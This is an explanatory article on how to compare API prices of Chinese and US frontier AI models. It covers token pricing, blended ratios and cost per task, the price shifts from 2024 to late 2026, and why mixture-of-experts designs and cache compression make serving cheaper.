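# The price gap between Chinese and US frontier AI models

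## How to calculate the price ratio

The price gap between Chinese and US frontier AI models is the difference between what developers pay to use the leading Chinese models and what they pay for US models of similar ability. The best-known Chinese models are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and MiniMax. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, the Chinese models have usually cost a fraction as much as the US ones. Any single figure for the gap ("30 times cheaper" is typical) depends on which two models are compared, on what day, and which costs are counted. By autumn 2026, a careful calculation still showed that Chinese models were much cheaper than the top US models, but that some small US models cost the same as Chinese models or less.

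Most software developers use these models through an API, a paid connection to the model, rather than running them on their own machines. The bill depends on how much text goes in and comes out, measured in tokens. DeepSeek's price list, *Models & Pricing*, defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognizes, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Many tokens are only parts of words. Model developers publish separate prices per million tokens for input, output and cached input. Input is the text a customer sends. Output is the text the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer. Cached input is text that the service has already processed and stored, and it costs less when the customer sends it again, as often happens in long conversations. The bill is the number of tokens of each kind times the price of that kind, added together.

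The price ratio is the US model's price divided by the Chinese model's price. A ratio of 10 means the Chinese model costs a tenth as much, and a ratio below 1 means it costs more. Calculating a useful ratio takes five steps: match two models by ability, fix the date and the host, choose a mix of tokens, divide the prices, and check the result against the cost of finishing a task.

### The steps, with an example from early 2025

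On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The company advertised R1 as equal to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and people continued to compare the two. Two months later, *AI race heats up* (Ngo, 2025) reported that o1's output cost nearly 30 times as much as R1's.

The first step is to match models by ability, because a low price per token doesn't save money if the model can't do the work. The usual measure is the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Ngo reported scores of 60 for R1, 62 for o1 and 66 for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released eleven days after R1. On ability, then, o3-mini is at least as good a US counterpart to R1 as o1 is. However, OpenAI launched o3-mini with three levels of reasoning effort, and Ngo does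 not say which level scored 66.

Both prices should come from the same day, and preferably from the developers' own pages. Prices can change within days. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026, the day before DeepSeek released a direct competitor. For R1, DeepSeek (2025) listed $0.55 per million tokens for input, $0.14 for cached input and $2.19 for output on the day of release, and DeepSeek's technical documentation gives the same figures. OpenAI's *o1* page lists $15, $7.50 and $60 for the same three categories. For o3-mini, the programmer Simon Willison noted $1.10 for input and $4.40 for output on launch day. OpenAI's *o1-mini* page confirms this indirectly, since it lists o1-mini at those prices and gives o3-mini the same price.

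R1 has open weights, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters, so its price depends on which company hosts it. Artificial Analysis' more recent *DeepSeek R1 (Jan '25)* page gives a median of $2.00 for input and $4.00 for output across the four companies that still offer the model. At those prices, o1 costs 7.5 times as much as R1 for input and 15 times as much for output, while o3-mini costs about half as much for input and a tenth more for output. Accuracy may also vary slightly between hosts, since some compress the model or run it with other settings. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves.

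The third step is the mix of tokens. A program that summarizes long documents buys mostly input, one that writes code from short instructions buys mostly output, and an agent that rereads its own history at every turn buys mostly cached input. A blended price folds the three list prices into one:

Blended price = (cached share × cached price) + (input share × input price) + (output share × output price)

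The shares of cached input, uncached input and output add up to 1. Artificial Analysis used to assume three parts input to one part output, with no caching, as in its *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. It now uses seven parts cached input, two parts uncached input and one part output. With the older mix, R1 costs (3 × $0.55 + $2.19) ÷ 4, or $0.96 per million tokens.

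What remains is division.

| Price per million tokens | R1 | o1 | o3-mini | o1 ÷ R1 | o3-mini ÷ R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.55 | $15.00 | $1.10 | 27.3 | 2.0 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | $4.40 | 27.4 | 2.0 |
| Blended, 3:1 | $0.96 | $26.25 | $1.93 | 27.3 | 2.0 |

The "nearly 30 times" figure was correct for o1 and R1. Using it after 31 January 2025 as the general gap between Chinese and US models ignored a US model that scored higher than R1 and cost twice as much. Without caching, the mix of input and output tokens hardly affects the ratio between o1 and R1, because OpenAI and DeepSeek both charged about four times as much for output as for input. With caching, the ratio rises from 27 to 33 under the newer 7:2:1 mix, because R1's cached input cost about a fifty-fourth of o1's.

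### Cost per task

A ratio of list prices compares the price of a token, but customers want finished work, and models differ in token efficiency, the number of tokens they need to complete a given task. *MALBO* (2025), a study of how to assemble teams of models cheaply, cites Alibaba's Qwen-3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as cases where token prices alone are a poor guide to the final bill. Reasoning models make the problem worse because they can write orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same benchmark, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analyzed 151 runs across seven benchmarks. It found that the extra tokens helped more on problems that need step-by-step inference than on questions of recall. A smaller problem is that developers split text into tokens differently, so a million tokens from one company and a million from another do not hold exactly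 the same amount of text.

Cost per task avoids all these problems. It is the average bill for completing one benchmark task. Artificial Analysis (2026) began to publish it for every model in June 2026, when it also started to count cached input. For each evaluation in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis counts five types of token: input, cache reads, cache writes (storing text for later reuse, which some services charge for), reasoning and answer. It multiplies each count by the model's price, adds up the results and divides by the number of tasks in the evaluation. Then it averages across the evaluations, weighting each as the index does. Artificial Analysis revised the method on 30 July 2026, which raised the estimates slightly and barely changed the models' relative positions.

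The weighting has a large effect on the cost per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a set of 91 long office-work tasks and a set of 3,000 short factual questions each count for 15% of the score in version 5.0 of the index. A dollar spent on the office tasks therefore adds 33 times as much to the cost per task as a dollar spent on the questions. Cost per task is in effect a price for long agentic jobs, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. The ranking may not hold for a company that wants a chatbot for short questions.

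Reasoning effort also affects the bill. Many models let the customer choose how long the model reasons, which changes the number of tokens used but not the list price. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' September 2026 comparison, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*. V4 Flash is the lighter of DeepSeek's two main models, and 0731 marks the version of 31 July.

| Model and effort setting | Index (v4.3) | Cost per task | Cost of whole suite |
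|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 22 | $0.01 | $27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 25 | $0.02 | $44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 32 | $0.04 | $108 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, xhigh | 35 | $0.09 | $179 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 38 | $0.18 | $320 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max | 35 | $0.22 | $474 |

Luna's cost per task rises about eighteenfold from the lowest setting to the highest, while its list price stays the same. A comparison is therefore incomplete if it names the model but not the setting.

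### A reversed gap: V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna

At the xhigh setting, Luna scored 35 points, the same as V4 Flash. Luna cost $0.09 per task and V4 Flash cost $0.22, so the ratio is 0.4, meaning that V4 Flash, the Chinese model, cost almost two and a half times as much. At its maximum setting, Luna scored three points higher than V4 Flash and still cost less.

V4 Flash cost more to run than Luna partly because of its prices. Per million tokens, Artificial Analysis used $0.44 for V4 Flash's input, $0.014 for its cached input and $1.32 for its output, against $0.20, $0.02 and $1.20 for Luna. The bigger reason is that V4 Flash used more tokens, about 242 million on the whole suite against Luna's 85 million. If those counts are for output, as they appear to be, output cost about $319 for V4 Flash and $102 for Luna. With Luna's token count, V4 Flash's output would have cost only $112. The rest of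 each bill, about $155 for V4 Flash and $77 for Luna, went on input, and that two-to-one gap roughly matches the gap in their input prices.

DeepSeek charges a peak rate and an off-peak rate, which is exactly half the peak rate. Artificial Analysis used the peak rate for the $0.22 figure. Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. These hours are the working day in Beijing and late evening and night in the United States, so a developer in New York who keeps office hours would pay only the off-peak rate.

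Halving every price halves the cost per task, to $0.11. Luna at xhigh is still cheaper, but now by a small margin (a ratio of about 0.8). With the 7:2:1 mix, the blended price ratio is 0.76 at peak and 1.5 off-peak, so someone who compared only the off-peak list prices would report that the US model costs 50% more, even though it finishes the same work for less. This error comes from ignoring token use, which is probably the most common mistake in such comparisons.

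A third price comes from Doubleword, which can sell access to V4 Flash 0731 because the model has open weights. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page lists $0.09 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.18 for output. At these prices the blended ratio is 3.5 in the Chinese model's favor, before adjusting for the extra tokens it uses. Doubleword charges less for results within 24 hours, $0.05 for input and $0.09 for output, but the fair comparison there is with OpenAI's batch prices.

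The price ratio depends as much on the date as on the host. When V4 Flash 0731 came out, DeepSeek charged $0.14 for input, $0.0028 for cached input and $0.28 for output. Luna's price had just been cut by 80%, and its blended price was 3 times DeepSeek's. That ratio has since fallen to 0.76, entirely because DeepSeek raised its prices.

### Other common errors

Many of the largest ratios in circulation come from comparing a cheap Chinese model with the most expensive US one, regardless of their scores. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger counterpart of V4 Flash, cost $0.04 per task, against $0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $1.78 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which gives ratios of about 25 and 45. These costs were measured from real bills, so they already account for token use, but the models differ in ability. V4 Pro scored 44 on the index, while GPT-5.5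 scored 55 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. Artificial Analysis printed the scores next to the costs, but headlines tend to include only the "45 times". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 46, would have been a much closer match. A ratio between unequal models can still be useful to a buyer who doesn't need the extra ability, but it doesn't measure the price gap at equal ability.

Mixing versions of the index also leads to wrong matches, and this error is harder to notice. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* page gave the model 50 points on version 4.1, but a few weeks later the same model had 35 on version 4.3 because the test had become harder. Version 4.3 dropped two evaluations, one on science questions and one on banking tasks, moved to a newer set of command-line tasks, and added three evaluations of office work. By late October 2026, version 5.0 had changed the list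 again. Someone who took the 50 from July and looked for a US model with 50 points in a September table would find a far more capable and more expensive model, and would calculate a ratio that is much too high. Costs aren't comparable between versions either, because the new tasks use different amounts of text.

Another mistake is to confuse the cost of one task with the cost of a full benchmark suite. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported that running V4 Flash through a full suite cost about three cents, which was actually the cost of one task. Artificial Analysis recorded a cost of $72.02 for the whole suite at the time, about 2,400 times as much. The article's comparisons are still valid, because its figures for other models ($1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $3.15 for Claude Fable 5) were also per task. But comparing the three cents with another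 model's suite cost would give a meaningless ratio. The $72 also isn't comparable with September's $474, because both DeepSeek's prices and the index had changed in between.

### The US government's comparisons

Like Artificial Analysis, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has measured the cost of models with similar ability. It has done so twice, with different results.

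In September 2025, NIST tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) and four US ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Its release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, announced that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, at a similar level of performance. This gives a US-to-DeepSeek price ratio of 0.65. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the US model was GPT-5 mini. The finding is good evidence that at least one US model had undercut DeepSeek by then. NIST's release also concluded that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable US models, but a single pair is too little evidence for such a broad claim, and the release also quotes the Commerce Secretary declaring that American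 AI "dominates".

In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro and chose a US model to compare it with by excluding every US model that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. On CAISI's scale of overall capability, it scored 749 and V4 Pro scored 800, which was close enough given the margins of error, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI then compared the cost of running each model on the tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more, so the ratio of the US model's cost to V4 Pro's ranged from about 2.1 down to 0.7.

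V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks, which their list prices would not have predicted. V4 Pro's input cost $1.74, against $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini. Its output was somewhat cheaper, at $3.48 against $4.50, and its cached input cost a fifth as much. The 7:2:1 blend gives a ratio of 0.92, which makes V4 Pro slightly more expensive. It was cheaper on the benchmarks because it either needed fewer tokens or benefited more from caching.

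CAISI removed the US models with much higher token prices before it began, so it was bound to find a ratio fairly near 1. Its comparison shows whether any US model offered similar ability at a similar price, but not what the typical US model of that ability cost. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts that a real customer would also pay for. Its next assessment of a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covered capability, security and safeguards but did not compare costs.

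The V4 Pro result also depends on the date of the prices. At another point in 2026, DeepSeek listed the model's input, cached input and output prices at exactly a quarter of those CAISI used. With the same token counts and OpenAI price, CAISI's range of 0.7 to 2.1 would have been 2.8 to 8.5.

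## How the ratio has moved since 2024

DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in May 2026, and that lower price would have changed CAISI's result. DeepSeek called the cut permanent but undid most of it in August. Both US and Chinese prices have swung like this since 2024, so a ratio can be out of date within weeks.

The table shows the ratio from May 2024 to November 2026. Against a US model of similar ability, the ratio stayed between about 1.4 and 3 until the spring of 2026, then jumped to about 8 in June. Since then it has ranged from 0.2 to 8, depending on which models are compared. Against the best US model, it fell from 43 to 1.4 and then rose to 30.

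| Date | Chinese model | Matched US model | Top US model | Ratio, matched | Ratio, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (78): $0.14, $0.28 | Claude 3 Haiku (75): $0.25, $1.25 | GPT-4o (89): $5, $15 | 2.9 | 43 |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (60): $0.55, $2.19 | o3-mini (66): $1.10, $4.40 | o1 (62): $15, $60 | 2.0 | 27 |
| Sept 2025 | Qwen3-Max: $1.20, $6 | GPT-5 Chat: $1.25, $10 | GPT-5: $1.25, $10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
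| Feb 2026 | GLM-5 (50): $1, $3.20 | GPT-5.2 (51): $1.75, $14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (57): $2, $12 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (52): $1.74, $3.48 | GPT-5.2 (51): $1.75, $14 | GPT-5.5 (60): $5, $30 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (44): $0.44, $0.87 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (46): $2, $12 | Claude Opus 4.8 (56): $5, $25 | 8.3 | 18 |
| June 2026 | MiniMax M3 (44): $0.30, $1.20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (46): $2, $12 | Claude Opus 4.8 (56): $5, $25 | 8.6 | 19 |
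| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (57): $3, $15 | Claude Opus 4.8 (56): $5, $25 | Claude Opus 5 (61): $5, $25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Aug 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, peak (53): $1.32, $3.96 | GPT-5.6 Luna (52): $0.20, $1.20 | Claude Opus 5 (61): $5, $25 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Oct 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, peak (45): $0.30, $1.20 | GPT-6.1 Sol (about 42 to 52): $2, $10 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58): $4, $20 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Oct 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (55): $2, $10 | GPT-6.1 Sol (about 52): $2, $10 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58): $4, $20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
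| Nov 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, peak (32): $0.30, $1.20 | GPT-6.1 Sol (35 to 55): $2, $10 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65): $8, $40 | 7.6 | 30 |
| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46): $2, $10 | GPT-6.1 Sol (35 to 55): $2, $10 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65): $8, $40 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Each cell gives the model's score in brackets, then its list prices for a million tokens of input and output. MiniMax M3's price dates from September. The ratios use the three-to-one blend without caching because the early models had no cached price. DeepSeek introduced caching in August 2024. From February 2026 on, the matched US model is the cheapest one that scored within three points of the Chinese model on the same version of the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.1 Sol has a range because its score depends on the effort setting, which a customer can lower to match a weaker model.

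The first and third rows use other measures of ability. The May 2024 scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The Qwen3-Max match comes from Text Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on answers. Alibaba reported that a preview of the model had ranked above GPT-5 Chat there.

### The 2024 price war and the cheap releases of 2025

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024 at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. ByteDance undercut V2's input price nine days later. On 21 May, Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long, its model for long documents, by 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released the same month, cost 43 times as much as V2 but was a much better model. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was closer to V2 in ability and cost about three times as much.

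Chinese models stayed cheap in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January at about a twenty-seventh of o1's price. When it released V3.2-Exp in September, it cut its prices by more than half, to $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens. MiniMax launched M2 the following month at $0.30 and $1.20, and charged the same for M3 a year later.

However, the prices of top US models fell faster. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, o1's successor, by 80%, and in August it released GPT-5 at about an eighth of o1's blended price. The best US model then cost 11 times as much as V3.2-Exp, but only 1.4 times as much as Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship. Alibaba charged more for prompts above 128,000 tokens. At that length, Qwen3-Max cost $3 for input and $15 for output, which made it more expensive than GPT-5 by the autumn of 2025.

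### Price rises in early 2026, then DeepSeek V4

Chinese prices began to rise in February 2026. Z.ai's new flagship, GLM-5, was more than twice as big as the model it replaced, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Z.ai charged $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, up from $0.60 and $2.20 for GLM-4.7, and raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. In April, Moonshot charged $0.95 and $4 for Kimi K2.6, up from $0.60 and $3 for K2.5.

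GLM-5 was still much cheaper than its nearest US match. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that running the whole Intelligence Index cost $547 with GLM-5 and $2,304 with GPT-5.2, a ratio of 4.2. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then the top model, cost only $892, or 1.6 times as much as GLM-5, and scored seven points higher.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April in two sizes. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) compared their prices with those of ten US models and found V4 Flash the cheapest small model and V4 Pro the cheapest large one. Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, the same as V2 two years earlier. V4 Pro was only moderately cheap for its performance, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost about twice as much and scored higher. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), V4 Pro scored 52 points and Kimi K2.6 scored 54, against 57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview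 and 60 for GPT-5.5.

The high ratios date from May, when DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by 75%. The cut started a new price war in China, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). In June, Artificial Analysis measured V4 Pro's cost at $0.04 per task. GPT-5.5 cost 25 times as much and scored 11 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost 45 times as much and scored 12 points higher. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's most expensive line of public models, scored 60 and cost $3.25 per task, about 80 times as much as V4 Pro. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much on a set of strategy and operations tasks, for a lead of 12 points.

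These ratios apply only to DeepSeek's models. In The Decoder's article, GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, cost $0.26 to $0.58 per task, depending on the kind of work, while V4 Flash cost less than $0.04 on every kind. GLM-5.2 therefore cost at least six times as much as V4 Flash.

### How the gap narrowed from both sides

Moonshot priced Kimi K3 close to the top US models, as Alibaba had done with Qwen3-Max in 2025. K3 cost $3 for input and $15 for output, more than three times as much as K2.6, but it was also far better. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported an index score of 57 for K3 in late July, one point above Opus 4.8 and four below the new Claude Opus 5. Both Claude models cost only 1.7 times as much as K3. By August, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash also scored 57, though on a slightly revised version of the index. Google charged $0.75 and $3.75 for it, a quarter of K3's price, under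 an offer that ran to the end of the year.

DeepSeek raised its prices in two steps. At the end of June, it announced that it would double its rates at peak hours, which DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared to electricity markets. In mid-August, it announced larger increases for its V4 models, according to Moon's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (2026). For V4 Flash at peak hours, the price of input roughly tripled, and cached input and output became about five times as expensive. Off-peak rates rose by 50% or more, depending on the type of token.

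*DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that V4 Pro's August version scored 53, up from 45 for the April preview. Its cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.25. V4 Pro had looked like a great bargain two months earlier, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a US model, now scored almost as high, at 52, and cost a fifth as much per task, at $0.05.

Luna was that cheap because OpenAI had cut its price by 80% on 30 July, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the cuts that followed. On 21 August OpenAI reduced the larger GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 for three months. On 22 September it replaced both models with GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, which were half the previous prices or less. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day at $4 and $20, a fifth below Opus 5, and cut the price of cached input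 by 60%. A week later OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the price of cached input to $0.10.

Lower list prices did not always reduce the cost of a task. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the Fable line's cached input price from $1 to $0.25. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that this saved about $1.40 per task, yet Fable 5.1 still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it produced about 1.7 times as much output.

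DeepSeek then lowered its prices again. Its V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output off-peak, and twice that at peak. DeepSeek said the new model was better than V4 Pro, and TechNode reported that from 14 September DeepSeek would send V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and bill them at the lower rate. For V4 Pro customers, the peak price of output fell by 70%, a month after the August rise.

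### One agent task at autumn 2026 prices

Blended prices that ignore caching are a poor guide to what agents cost to run, because most of their input is cached. For example, a task might use a million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 20,000 output tokens. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the 900,000 cached tokens cost $0.09, the other 100,000 input tokens cost $0.20, and the output costs $0.20, for a total of $0.49. The table leaves out the fees some companies charge for writing to the cache.

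| Model | Input, cached input, output | Index (v5) | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15, $0.003, $0.60 | 32 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30, $0.006, $1.20 | 32 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.01, $0.50 | – | $0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, $0.10, $10 | 55 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $0.20, $20 | 58 | $0.98 |

The score of 32 is for V4.1 Flash 1017, DeepSeek's update of 17 October. At peak hours, Sol costs 8 times as much as V4.1 Flash and Opus 5.5 costs 16 times as much. Off-peak, both ratios double. GPT-6 Luna costs the same as V4.1 Flash off-peak and half as much at peak, but it has no index score here, so this compares only prices. On version 4.3 of the index, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 38 and V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 45. At the rates in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen,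 2026), Kimi K3 would cost $0.87, much closer to Opus 5.5 than to DeepSeek.

Cache reads make up 88% of the tokens in this task but only 18% of Sol's cost, so caching matters less here than some accounts suggest. Woolf puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of coding agents' spending on tokens, but that looks more like their share of the tokens themselves.

The calculation also overstates DeepSeek's price advantage by assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* page gives a cost per task of $0.26 at peak rates. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task at its highest effort setting and scored about seven points more, on a slightly earlier version of the index. The ratio of these costs is 2.8 rather than 8, and Sol's lower settings cost less still. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that no model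 from any country offered the same ability for less at any of Sol's settings. V4.1 Flash was on sale by then, but the stronger October version was not.

### Index v5

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October at $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was exactly the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of OpenAI's largest model, GPT-6 Astra, and behind only Opus 5.5, which scored 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the top, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

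Four days later, the lead over open-weight models had grown from 3 points to 12, after Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with version 5. Opus 5.5 still scored 58 on the new version, but K3.1 Pro scored 46. Among models whose weights were already available, V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 32 each. Both were below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

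The models had not changed in those four days, so the whole difference comes from changes to the test. Version 5 gives more weight to science, where the Chinese models did badly. On one set of research tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Version 5 also takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Either change could have widened the gap, and the published scores don't separate their effects. K3.1 Pro still had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, so the weakness isn't general.

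The new scores also change which models are comparable in ability. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were two points apart and Astra cost five times as much, so a price ratio of 5 at equal ability would have been defensible. On version 5, Astra is 11 points ahead. The better match for K3.1 Pro is now GPT-6.1 Sol at a reduced effort setting, and the ratio of their list prices is 1.

Prices also varied widely among US models in Version 5. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27, though their scores were only three points apart. A company can save more by switching from Opus 5.5 to Sol than by switching from Sol to K3.1 Pro at the same list price.

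### November and December 2026

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, so the model's price can now vary by host. DeepSeek released no new model that month, so V4.1 Flash 1017 remained its latest. On 13 November it released a set of services for developers, such as web search and file reading.

US developers continued to offer more performance for the price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra, and cut the cached price from $1 to $0.40. It kept GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, the same list price as K3.1 Pro. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Sol scored 57, which is 11 points more than K3.1 Pro and equal to GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than the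 60 of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Among cheaper models, Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 at a third of the cost per task. Of the Chinese models scored at the launch of version 5, only K3.1 Pro scored higher than Muse Ember.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top model at the start of December, with 65 points. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists it at $8 and $40, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Its blended price is 30 times that of V4.1 Flash at peak hours, so the common claim that Chinese models are 30 times cheaper is correct for this pair, but Fable 5.2 scores 33 points higher. Despite the lower list price, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, about twice what Fable 5.1 cost in October.

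By mid-November, little of the price gap remained between Chinese and US models of equal ability, at least for long agentic work. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on Artificial Analysis' cost frontier, the set of models that no cheaper model matches or beats on score. For every Chinese model compared, some US model was at least as good and at least as cheap per task. Developers who run DeepSeek's models outside peak hours could still pay less than they would for equivalent US models.

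## Why Chinese models are priced lower

The price of a token covers the cost of serving it plus a margin. Serving means running the finished model for customers, and most of the cost is chips. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving, before research and other overheads. So:

Price = serving cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A company with a gross margin of 50% charges twice what serving costs, and one with a margin of 90% charges ten times what it costs. A tenfold price ratio could therefore come from a US model that costs ten times as much to serve, a much higher US margin, or some of both. For DeepSeek, low serving costs seem to explain most of the gap. Z.ai and MiniMax also have thin margins, and all three companies rely on investors to pay for research.

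### What makes a model cheap to serve

Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the idle experts add almost no computation. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, notes that DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, an 18-fold reduction.

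V4.1 Flash activates a much smaller share of its parameters. It uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters (1.4%) when it reads input and 16 billion (2.9%) when it writes output (DeepSeek, 2026). The bank UBS estimates that some Chinese models activate up to about 10% of their parameters and some US models 15% to 30%, TechNode reported. The top US developers don't publish these numbers, so the US range is largely guesswork.

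A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory, even the idle ones, because it may use any of them for the next token. It therefore needs many chips, and it is cheap to run only when many customers share those chips.

Memory also has to hold the key-value cache. For each token it processes, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The service stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the conversation and sits in high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive memory next to the processor. The model's parameters take up part of this memory, and the remaining space limits how many conversations the chips can handle at once.

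V4.1 Flash's cache needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation's, so the same memory holds four times as many conversations of a given length. It also needs an eighth as much space on the solid-state drives where DeepSeek keeps cached input between requests. *Position* (2026) collected measurements for models of about 65 billion parameters. A chip with a standard cache ran 8 requests at a time and used about 3.5 joules per token, while one with the compressed type of cache that DeepSeek introduced in V2 ran 24 requests and used about 1.1 joules per token. The measurements come from different set-ups, so the threefold energy saving is approximate.

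Running many requests together in a batch saves money because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can use them, and fetching them once for a hundred customers costs little more than for one. But every customer waits longer.

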